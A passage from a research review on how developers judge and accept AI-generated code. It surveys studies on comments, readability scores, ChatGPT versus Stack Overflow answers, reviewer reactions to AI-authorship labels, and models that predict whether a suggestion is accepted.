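It's also unclear why block comments did better than inline ones. Block comments have more room, and in the invented example above, only the block version explains why the program needs to catch an error, so participants may have been responding to the extra information rather than the layout. Figl and colleagues also suggest that a carefully written block comment may seem more polite. They cite a 2023 survey of 102 people that found no considerable difference in helpfulness between the two types.

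The study was set in a question-and-answer forum. Figl and colleagues argue that their findings are also relevant to AI assistants, and raise the possibility of prompting them to write block comments. The relevance to AI assistants is an inference, because participants didn't rate any answers presented as AI output. Participants were also mostly students and contacts of the researchers, and they worked with short Python snippets.

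### Comments on code from an assistant

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested part of that inference. They gave each of 173 programmers one of five problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, to solve in JavaScript. Participants first worked alone for up to ten minutes. They then received a solution from ChatGPT, labelled as AI-generated, and could use all, some or none of it to improve their own. The solution included comments in half of the experimental conditions.

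Li and colleagues measured how similar each final submission was to the AI code, rather than asking participants what they thought of it. If 12 lines of a 20-line submission match lines in a 15-line AI solution, the AI code makes up 60% of the submission, and the participant has used 80% of the AI code. The researchers calculated both percentages for exact line matches and again with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs. They combined the four results into one score. All four ignored comments, so copying comments alone couldn't raise the score.

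Participants used more of the AI code when it had comments (coefficient 0.336, p = 0.027). The effect is modest, about a third of a standard deviation if the combined usage score is standardised, as such scores usually are. The whole statistical model explains less than 5% of the variation in how much code people used. The paper gives the model's overall p-value as 0.46, which would mean the model was not statistically significant, but this looks like a misprint because the reported F statistic of 2.724 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046.

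Experience made no detectable difference to the effect of comments (p = 0.922). Participants' stated trust in or fear of AI code generators didn't predict how much of the code they used either. Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code, while experts may take them as a sign of quality. They didn't test either explanation.

The experiment supports the inference from the forum study because participants knew the code was AI-generated, and the experiment measured what they did rather than what they said. But it didn't compare block and inline comments, so the advice to ask an assistant for block comments in particular still rests on the forum study.

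The experiment also shares the forum study's main gap, because every AI solution was correct and passed all of LeetCode's tests. Comments encouraged developers to use more of the code, which was a good decision in this case. Li and colleagues recommend that makers of coding assistants include comments to increase adoption. If the assistant were less reliable, comments might also lead developers to use more code with bugs.

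### Can comments hide mistakes?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten AI-written assertions about short Python functions. They could assume each function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

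Some assertions had no comment. The others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or added one and left out another. For example, one function returns the items that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. A correct assertion checks all three conditions. The comment that leaves one out says that the items appear in both lists and are sorted, but doesn't mention duplicates.

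The researchers had expected comments to help, but participants were not significantly more accurate with exact comments than with none, and they spent longer on the task (about 115 seconds against 94). With incomplete comments, participants judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. Kaufman and colleagues treat that comparison as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

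An incomplete comment can make people more confident in a judgement without making the judgement more accurate. The evidence that it lowers accuracy is fairly weak, since it comes from one of several comparisons and barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Also, the participants were judging assertions, which are much shorter than most AI suggestions. But the way they read resembles Brooks's model. In 31 of 50 responses from a follow-up with ten other programmers, the programmer started with the English description and then used the code to confirm it.

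Li and colleagues cite research by Börstler and Paech in which even code with poor comments seemed more readable than code with none. Poor comments are common in human-written code too. Figl and colleagues describe a study of 899 inline comments in three Java projects, where the most frequent faults were misleading comments and comments that repeated the code.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to follow an AI tool's advice to accept or reject a code change. Fuller explanations of the advice made them trust the tool more. Trust didn't correlate with following the advice, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect. The most detailed explanations led participants to reject the advice more often, perhaps because they gave people more to disagree with.

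Developers want code changes to come with an explanation. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were reluctant to accept changes without one, even when the changes had passed automated checks. An explanation can include the reason for a change, which test results can't show.

### Structure, naming and length

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues interviewed 15 developers to find out what they notice about how code looks (*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, 2024). They showed each developer three AI-generated snippets at a time and asked which two were most alike and how the third differed. The answers formed pairs of opposites, such as "flat and linear" and "overly nested". This method, called the repertory grid, lets people use their own categories instead of choosing from a researcher's list.

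The developers produced 123 of these contrasts, which the researchers sorted into 12 groups.

| Aspect of the code | Contrasts |
|---|---|
| Structure | 30 |
| Style | 15 |
| Naming | 14 |
| Enough information about the context | 11 |
| Familiar patterns | 9 |
| Reading flow | 8 |
| Several actions on one line | 8 |
| A goal the reader can understand | 7 |
| Length | 7 |
| Nesting | 6 |
| Visual organisation | 4 |
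| Magic numbers | 3 |

A magic number is a number used in code without a name to explain it, like the 4 in the broken word-count function. Comments aren't a separate group here, and some of the prompts included an instruction to leave out explanations. The counts measure how often developers mentioned each aspect when comparing snippets, not how much it would change a rating. Good structure might matter less than a good name but come up more often because the snippets differed more in structure.

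Experiments have not fully tested what developers say about naming and length. Figl and colleagues list variable names and comment length among the features that future experiments could vary. Avidan and Feitelson's small experiment showed that a misleading name can lead a reader to the wrong answer, but it measured understanding, not helpfulness. Developers in the study by Sergeyuk and colleagues wanted code that was both informative and concise, so it can't be assumed that they would find either the shortest or the longest version most helpful.

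Preferences also vary between people. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solved the same problem. The snippets in each pair differed in one respect: the amount of commenting, the division into functions, readability, or how efficiently the code used time and memory. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair. One pair of functions generated Fibonacci numbers and differed mainly in how many comments they had. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while the other two preferred the one with few comments.

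This complicates the forum result. Figl and colleagues compared comments with no comments and found a clear average preference for comments, but an assistant usually has to choose between some comments and many. The right number will depend on the reader. A developer who knows what a Fibonacci sequence is, for example, may not want a comment on every step.

Neat code isn't necessarily easy to maintain. *SWE-CI* (2026) compares AI-generated code with human solutions on problems that the AI had solved. The AI code tended to do better on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. The human code tended to have simpler logic and do better on a maintainability index, which takes account of how many separate paths run through the code. Many developers can judge naming and line length at a glance, but unnecessarily complicated logic takes longer to notice.

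Complex code can also make reviewers less careful. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, reviewers accepted incorrect changes more often when the surrounding code was complex. The complex code was harder to check and accepting a change took only one action, so the higher acceptance rate presumably doesn't mean that reviewers found the code more appealing.

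### Automatic readability scores

A company could train an assistant to write readable code if developers could agree on what makes code readable. Researchers have built several models that label code as readable or unreadable, and report accuracies of 80% or more on code that people had already rated. Sergeyuk and colleagues tested four of these models on 120 runnable Java snippets from ChatGPT, each no longer than 50 lines. They asked 390 programmers to score snippets on the 12 aspects from the interviews and then say whether each snippet was readable.

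The programmers labelled 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable by majority vote. The researchers dropped the other 11, which had no clear majority. They then compared the labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Snippets it labelled readable, out of 120 | Correlation with programmers' labels |
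|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett | 118 | −0.036 |
| Dorn | 77 | −0.038 |

Only the Scalabrino model's labels had any real relationship with the programmers' judgments. It uses 104 features, including the words in the code, while Posnett's model uses three, all based on the code's size and vocabulary. Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a model that labelled every snippet readable would be right for 93 of the 109 snippets (85%) but would find none of the unreadable ones. Posnett's model came close to doing this. It labelled only two snippets unreadable, and the programmers had not labelled either one unreadable.

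The models did poorly partly because the programmers hardly agreed with each other about readability, and a model can't match a shared standard if there isn't one. The programmers' agreement was 0.14 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was only 0.16 among advanced developers. These scores may be low partly because most of the snippets were readable, which makes a chance-corrected score fall sharply with each disagreement.

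Developers on the same team may share a standard of readability. In a follow-up by the same group, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), the developers all had experience contributing regularly to a particular codebase, and their agreement on readability was 0.78. The two studies used different statistics, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the increase in agreement is too big to dismiss. Agreement was lower on some related questions, such as whether the code used familiar patterns (0.53). A readability score trained on one team's judgements might therefore work well for that team but poorly for others.

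Replacing the older models with a large language model doesn't remove the problem. Mokhova and colleagues had five language models rate the same pairs that their experts rated. Most of the models chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings had a more human-like spread, but often differed from the experts' on individual pairs.

### Fit with the rest of the project

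The experiments on comments used self-contained problems, so they couldn't measure whether code suited an existing project, which users of real assistants care about a great deal. In the marketplace reviews that Lyu and colleagues analysed, the most common compliment about suggestions, with 39 mentions, was that they matched what the user expected.

Reviewers were more divided on whether suggestions were helpful, with 14 positive mentions and 17 negative. A suggestion that wasn't entirely accurate could still count as helpful if it gave the user a useful hint. Reviewers also complained eight times about redundant or incomplete suggestions. One found the suggestions too long, saying that the assistant "constantly barfs words on the screen", while another found them too short, saying that it predicted only one character at a time.

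Many of the other complaints were about the context the assistant could use. Among reviewers who mentioned how well an assistant interpreted the code and instructions it was given, 73% were positive. Among those who mentioned its ability to find relevant code in the project or retain earlier parts of a conversation, only 38% were positive. One user complained that the assistant couldn't access definitions in files that weren't open. Another wrote that "my code looks like Frankenstein" because the assistant kept contradicting its earlier recommendations.

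These reviews date from 2024 or earlier, and agents that search a project for related code have since become much more common, so the complaints may be less frequent now. But they concern how well pieces of code fit together, which neither comments nor a readability score can capture, and each piece of the "Frankenstein" code might have earned a high rating on its own.

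## Do developers judge AI answers differently from human-written ones?

Developers who prefer an AI answer to a human-written one may be responding to the answer itself, since AI and human answers differ in style and accuracy, or to what they think of the source. Most comparisons don't separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers have to show people the same code under different labels, or hide the source so well that nobody can guess it.

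### Signs of quality on a forum and in a chat

Stack Overflow gives readers several clues to an answer's quality. The person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted, which means it solved their problem and met their expectations, as Ellmann and Schnecke (2018) explain in *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow*. Other members vote on answers, and each answer shows its score. Members also build a reputation, and they can leave comments that correct an answer or ask for clarification.

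Nobody else sees the answer a developer gets in a private chat with an AI model, so nobody else can object to it, as they could on Stack Overflow. *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (Li, Mynatt and colleagues, 2023) found developers discussing this in Reddit posts from ChatGPT's first five months. The study collected 1,758 posts and analysed 200 of them closely. One user wrote that "ChatGPT only helps if you can judge whether its answer is correct", but that you know a Stack Overflow answer with 50 upvotes is correct. Others complained that ChatGPT invented software libraries and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

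They also had good reasons to like ChatGPT that didn't depend on whether its answers were correct. It replied in seconds, compared with an average of about 11 minutes on Stack Overflow, and users could ask follow-up questions. It was also polite, while many found Stack Overflow hostile to beginners. One user compared ChatGPT to "an infinitely patient college professor".

The posts came from people who chose to write about a new product, so they don't show how common these views were. Some of the complaints are also out of date. At the time, ChatGPT had no access to anything published after 2021 and often gave no links to documentation, while current assistants can search the web and cite what they find.

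In *The Impact of Surface Features on Choice of (in)Secure Answers by Stackoverflow Readers*, Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2022, first published online in 2020) studied 1,188 people who read Stack Overflow threads without taking part in them. They tested whether readers' choice of answer depended on the detail of the explanation, the answer's score, the accepted mark or the security of the code. The detail of the explanation affected which answers people chose (p < 0.01), but the score and the accepted mark had no detectable effect. The reasons participants gave suggested that an answer's appearance could make them falsely confident in it, whether or not the code worked or was secure.

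Figl and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that upvotes influence developers, but it found no such effect. Their own study found no effect of scores either. If readers mostly ignore votes, votes can't do much to steer them away from insecure code.

Relying on Stack Overflow can also lead to less secure code. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, 54 Android developers wrote security-related code under time pressure. Those who could only use Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who could only use the official documentation or books. Human-written answers are therefore a flawed standard for judging AI answers.

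### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024). They gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The sample had similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and included both popular and obscure ones. The researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources.

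The study found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. A single error was enough to count an answer as incorrect, so the 52% includes otherwise sound explanations with one wrong statement. ChatGPT did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect) than on older ones (47%), probably because its training data had less about the newer topics. The study also classed 77% of the answers as verbose, meaning that they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

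Many of the errors were hard to spot. Over half of the incorrect answers contained a conceptual error, usually because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When the code itself was wrong, the most common faults were bad logic (48%) and incorrect use of a library or function (39%). Only 2% were syntax errors, which are the easiest to catch because they usually stop the program from running.

Kabir and colleagues used the accepted human answers as a reference and didn't check them in the same way, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 52% for AI answers.

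They then asked 12 programmers, all but one of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five of the eight questions. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. The two answers to each question had the same formatting and appeared in random order, without source labels. Participants could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the original thread.

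| Quality | Mean rating of human answers (out of 5) | Mean rating of ChatGPT answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness* | 3.89 | 3.98 |

\* The difference is not statistically significant.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Li, Mynatt and colleagues report that people preferred ChatGPT in 39% of cases, but in the final version of the paper, 39% is the rate of missed errors.

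When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if each question came up equally often, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers picked by coin toss would have been wrong. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. A more cautious reading than "errors made the answers more attractive" is that people's preference for ChatGPT had little to do with whether its answer was right.

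In interviews, 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they presumably thought the wrong answers they chose were right. Seven said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had made them believe an incorrect answer. Six said language influenced their preferences. Four of those liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured style, while the other two preferred the more casual human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

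Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. But participants who knew a topic well weren't measurably better at spotting errors in it, although a study this small could only have detected a large difference.

Another weakness of the design is that participants' opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings. The researchers hid the source of each answer, but participants correctly guessed which one came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, mainly from its formal language and its length.

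In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), seven participants compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones on 40 questions about Java and Python. They identified the AI answer for 86% of the questions, which may have influenced their ratings. They scored the human answer higher overall in 54% of the comparisons and the AI answer higher in 11%. They thought 84% of the human answers fully addressed the question, compared with 52% of the AI answers.

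The human answers in these studies also had an advantage, because the people who asked the questions had already accepted them. A developer who posts a new question might get a worse answer or none at all.

### Which source helped students more?

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, measured how well students programmed with ChatGPT or Stack Overflow instead of asking which answers they liked. They divided 44 students into two groups of similar ability, one for each tool. The students worked on algorithm problems, a task that required software libraries, and debugging. The researchers scored the resulting code out of 100, mostly by running tests.

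| Task | Mean score with ChatGPT | Mean score with Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging | 65.9 | 84.2 |

The ChatGPT group was also faster on the algorithm problems, but both groups took about the same time on the other tasks. Students said ChatGPT quickly gave them code and ideas, while Stack Overflow often had nothing about their specific problem. When debugging, they could search Stack Overflow for an error message and find someone who had already fixed the same error.

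These students knew which source they were using, but their opinion of it couldn't directly change a test score. The results suggest that preferring ChatGPT could be sensible even when it made many mistakes, since for some tasks the alternative was almost no help. The debugging result is less certain because only six students did one of the two debugging tasks.

Recent studies may test older models. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) compared accepted human answers with answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, in work that began in May 2023. It also measured reliability by an AI answer's similarity to the accepted one, which can penalise a good answer that takes a different approach. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the human answer in some way, but only 52% contained an error.

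### Hints from GPT-4 and from teachers

Human answers no longer came out ahead in a comparison that included a stronger model. *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) looked at hints for beginners stuck while writing Java. For each of four pieces of unfinished student code, five experienced teachers wrote one hint each, and four AI models produced another 20 using five prompts.

Java teachers then saw the hints two at a time, without being told the source, and chose the better one. The researchers had removed greetings such as "Certainly!" from the AI hints. They used the choices to rank the hints for each piece of code.

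GPT-4's hints ranked highest on average, followed by the human hints, then those from GPT-3.5 and the other models. With its best prompts, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the human experts, although each combination of model and prompt produced only four hints. This order is consistent with the 2023 studies, in which people also preferred human answers to GPT-3.5's. Those participants may have preferred the human answers because they were better, rather than out of prejudice against AI.

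Brown and colleagues also examined which features of a hint predicted its rank. Length was the most important, and hints of 80 to 160 words did best. Reading level came next, with simpler language doing better. Knowing which model or person had written the hint helped little in predicting its rank once such features were taken into account. A positive tone made no difference, although some participants in Kabir and colleagues' study said they liked ChatGPT's politeness.

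Errors mattered less than length or reading level. Whether a hint was partly incorrect was only about a quarter as important as its length in predicting its rank. Most of the errors were subtle. For example, several hints suggested comparing a string with `'a'`, which in Java is a single character and never equals a string, even `"a"`, so a student who followed the hint would have got code that looked right but never worked.

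The teachers may have missed some of these errors because they read quickly. They took an average of 46 seconds to choose between two hints totaling 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at a normal speed. The teachers weren't necessarily careless, since they could tell at a glance that a hint was too long for a beginner. They were choosing what would help a student learn, so the result may not apply to developers choosing code for their own projects.

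### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Developers usually know when an AI assistant wrote the code they are reading, and projects increasingly label AI contributions. In surveys, many reviewers say knowing that code is AI-generated makes them more cautious.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. Of the practitioners, 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

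| Answer | Human-written pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would count their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The last row suggests that the concern is partly about people. A reviewer can ask a human author why they made a change, and may know from past work whether to trust them. If an agent wrote the code, the person who submitted it might not understand it either.

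*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found a similar gap when it asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written change lower and 39 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation, so these results probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship.

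Surveys like these also encourage people to report a difference. Someone who has just described how they review human code may feel they should be stricter with AI code, whether or not they are in practice.

### The same code under different labels

Experiments with labels avoid that problem. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran one with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in late 2025. All of them reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. Each piece came with a short description of the change, ending with a note that the author had or had not used AI to help generate the code. The researchers randomly assigned this note and the supposed author's title, which was either "Level 1 Engineer", a junior position, or "Principal Engineer".

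The AI label had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments they left. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), so a large drop is unlikely. But participants rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it.

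Some participants may have overlooked the sentence about AI, which would make any effect look smaller. The researchers didn't ask whether people had noticed it, but the written feedback shows that at least some had read it. The feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases when the label said the author had used AI, and in 7 of 236 when the label said the author hadn't.

Other experiments have found that reviewers penalize AI use. Butler and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, whose ratings fell by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had. Only 41% of people in that study had adopted AI, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. The penalty may therefore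 shrink as more reviewers use AI, although early adopters could also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Huang and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, showed 37 students code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted slightly fewer of the changes with the machine label, but the supposed machine author was an automatic repair tool from before the era of language models. More recently, the 385 developers in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* saw a code change labelled as the work of a human or an AI, and the label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted the change.

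The most recent experiments found little or no bias from the label, while most reviewers in the surveys said they trusted AI code less. One likely reason is that the surveys asked about changes written mostly by an AI system, while the Microsoft experiment involved a named colleague who had used AI as a tool and was still responsible for the result. Reviewers may care less about whether the author used AI than about whether someone understands the code and will take responsibility for it.

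People's accounts of what influences them are also unreliable. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of pull requests in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% said they had.

Labelling code as AI-generated can change how carefully someone checks it, even if it doesn't change the rating. In a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, also summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired AI-generated code, but only some knew where it came from. Those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants couldn't reliably recognise the AI code without help. The people who compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow found this much easier, probably because they saw both answers and could go by the prose as well as the code.

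Telling people the source also increased their workload in that experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when nearly every change has an AI label, reviewers may tire of the extra effort and stop noticing the label.

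## What leads developers to accept a suggestion?

Logs from one large company suggest that who the developer is, and even which version of the editor they have, predicts acceptance better than anything recorded about the suggestion itself. Developers usually say they accept a suggestion because it did what they wanted or saved them some typing.

### The reasons developers give

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) asked 410 developers in January 2023 how they used these tools. The main attractions were convenience and speed. Among regular users, 86% said autocompletion was an important reason for using an assistant, 76% cited finishing tasks faster, 68% cited not having to go online to recall syntax, and only half cited finding possible solutions. When asked where the tools worked best, developers most often mentioned repetitive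 code (78 times) and code with simple logic (68).

Developers who gave up on generated code mostly said it didn't do what they needed. Forty-three percent often gave up because the code didn't perform the intended action, and 34% because it didn't meet another requirement, such as speed. Only 12% often gave up because they didn't understand the code, and 10% because it was too complicated.

The survey also asked how they checked generated code.

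| Way of checking | Developers who often did it |
|---|---|
| Looking over the code quickly | 74% |
| Using a syntax checker or similar tool | 71% |
| Running the code | 69% |
| Examining the logic in depth | 64% |
| Consulting documentation | 38% |

These figures describe developers and don't show what share of suggestions they glance at or study. A developer who glances at 50 suggestions a day and studies three of them could reasonably say they often do both.

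Only 5.6% said they often had trouble understanding the code, but respondents can't report misunderstandings they haven't noticed. For example, the developers who misread `replaceChars` in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment would have said they understood it.

The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. Liang and colleagues recruited them from people who had followed or copied projects related to Copilot and a rival assistant, Tabnine. Only about 4% of those invited replied.

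### Going faster and exploring

What developers want from a suggestion depends on whether they already know what to write. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them academics, use Copilot on tasks such as building a chat program and plotting data. The programmers talked through what they were doing, and the researchers looked for patterns in the recordings. They found that the programmers switched between two modes, which the paper calls acceleration and exploration.

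In acceleration mode, the programmer knows what comes next and uses the assistant to write it faster. One participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted `client_conn.send_message()`. Participants in this mode checked suggestions by looking for the function names, loops and branches they expected to see. One rejected a solution straight away because it used a loop and they wanted recursion. Another said they trusted a suggestion more "the closer that suggestion is to the mental image I hold in my head".

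In exploration mode, the programmer isn't sure how to proceed and uses the assistant to find out. Participants in this mode read more carefully, looked things up, and were much more willing to accept code that wasn't quite right. One accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Another accepted 15 lines and deleted everything but the branching structure.

| | Acceleration | Exploration |
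|---|---|---|
| What the programmer compares the code with | The code they were about to write | A goal they can describe but don't know how to reach |
| Usual check | A glance at names and structure | Line-by-line reading, often with documentation |
| A suggestion that is nearly right | Rejected, unless the repair is obvious | Often accepted and edited |
| A long suggestion | An interruption | Something to take apart |

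A developer might reject a correct 16-line function while accelerating and accept a faulty one while exploring, and both decisions could be sensible. One participant who was accelerating said "Oh God, no" after looking at a 16-line suggestion for four seconds.

Programmers miss mistakes for different reasons in each mode. In acceleration mode, they have a version of the code in mind, which helps them notice differences. Someone about to type `ranking[3]` in the word-count example would have a good chance of spotting the 4. But they check the suggestion with the quick, top-down reading that Brooks described, so they can miss a mistake if the names and structure look right. One participant who often accepted familiar-looking function names said they "could have been fooled" if they hadn't checked that the functions existed.

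Programmers in exploration mode check suggestions more, but they know less about the code they are checking. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. They didn't recognise the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated repair, and never finished the task.

More careful reading didn't always come with more testing. In acceleration mode, developers spent a larger share of their checking time running the code than they did in exploration mode. Barke and colleagues point out that exploratory code is often too incomplete to run, and that reading it line by line takes up most of the time.

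The participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating. That ratio is weak evidence of how developers divide their time in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included unfamiliar libraries. Participants with more experience in the programming language spent more of their time accelerating.

### What one company's logs show

Interviews and observation can't easily show which of these influences matters most over thousands of decisions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 logged interactions (66,239 in the body of the paper) with an inline completion assistant at a large technology company. The logs cover 113 developers on 12 projects over six months.

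Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features covering the developer's recent history, the project's recent history, and the circumstances of the suggestion itself. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and had a Cliff's delta of at least 0.147 in either direction. Cliff's delta measures the size of a difference. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher value than a randomly chosen rejected one, minus the probability that it has a lower value.

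| Kind of feature | What accepted suggestions had, compared with rejected ones |
|---|---|
| Developer's history | A higher past acceptance rate and more past acceptances; a larger share of each suggestion accepted; longer gaps between suggestions; longer suggestions on average; longer average waits for them |
| Project's history | A higher past acceptance rate and more past acceptances; a larger share of each suggestion accepted; longer average waits; less code before the cursor on average |
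| The suggestion and its setting | An older version of the editor |

Only one feature in the last row passed both tests. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the code above it, the time it took to generate, and the time of day did not.

Jiang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in length or waiting time between the individual suggestions developers accepted and those they didn't. Accepted suggestions were longer and took more time only in the averages for a developer or project. This undermines the paper's conclusion that developers will wait for longer, better suggestions. Developers who usually receive long suggestions may accept more of them for some other reason, such as the kind of work they do.

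The researchers then trained a small neural network, CSAP, to predict each decision from 12 of the features before the developer saw the suggestion. They used the earliest 80% of the data for training and tested the network on the remaining 13,248 interactions, where its accuracy was 0.973.

That number is less impressive than it looks. The paper's other results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the test suggestions, well below the 27% that Ziegler and colleagues reported for Copilot. A program that always predicted rejection would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.90. Out of 1,000 suggestions, CSAP's results would look roughly like this.

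| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| CSAP predicts acceptance | 84 | 14 |
| CSAP predicts rejection | 13 | 889 |

A company that used CSAP as a filter would spare its developers 889 unwanted suggestions and lose 13 that they would have accepted.

The researchers also built a balanced test set from all the accepted suggestions and an equal number of rejected ones. CSAP scored 0.922 on this set, where guessing would score 0.5, so it predicts acceptance well. The two alternatives they tried did badly. A language model given the same features scored 0.864 on the original data, worse than always predicting rejection, and 0.493 on the balanced data. The filter the company was already using scored 0.574 on the original data and 0.384 on the balanced data.

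### What a good prediction can't explain

Eleven of CSAP's 12 features are totals or averages for the developer or the project, and the twelfth is the editor version. None describes the suggestion itself, so two suggestions shown to the same developer a minute apart would get almost the same prediction, even if one was correct and the other was nonsense.

For CSAP to be so accurate, acceptances must be heavily concentrated in certain combinations of developer, project and editor version. This suggests that some developers, in some settings, accept most of the suggestions they see, while others accept almost none. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers judge each suggestion mainly on its merits.

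The editor version was the most useful feature. Without it, accuracy fell from 0.973 to 0.899 on the original data, about the same as always predicting rejection, and from 0.922 to 0.826 on the balanced data. Removing the developer's past acceptance rate caused the next largest drop on the original data, 0.065.

Jiang and colleagues used the editor version as a stand-in for the version of the AI model, which the company kept confidential. They propose that suggestions became less relevant as software libraries changed and the model's training data went out of date. That's possible, but newer editors generally came with newer models, so one might have expected acceptance to rise. The editor version could also reflect when the suggestion appeared, which team the developer was on, or a change in how often the assistant interrupted. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show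 that going back to an old editor would make developers accept more code.

Past acceptance has the same problem. A developer who accepted many suggestions last week may trust the tool, write a lot of repetitive code, work in a language the model handles well, or press Tab readily. Each of these would help predict this week's decisions, but a company trying to improve its assistant would need to respond to each differently.

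Acceptance rates also varied widely, from 14% to 61%, among the 21 programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues, although the programmers were working on different tasks.

CSAP would probably do less well with developers outside the study. The researchers tested it on later suggestions to the same 113 developers, so it may partly have learned their habits.

### Accepting now and checking later

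Developers accept some suggestions only provisionally. Programmers in a study by Mozannar and colleagues labeled their Copilot sessions, which makes it possible to compare acceptance rates by what they were doing while a suggestion was on screen.

| What the programmer was doing | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Deferring thought for later | 98% |
| Thinking about or checking the suggestion | 80% |
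| Thinking about new code to write | 12% |
| Writing a prompt | 11% |
| Writing new code | 7% |

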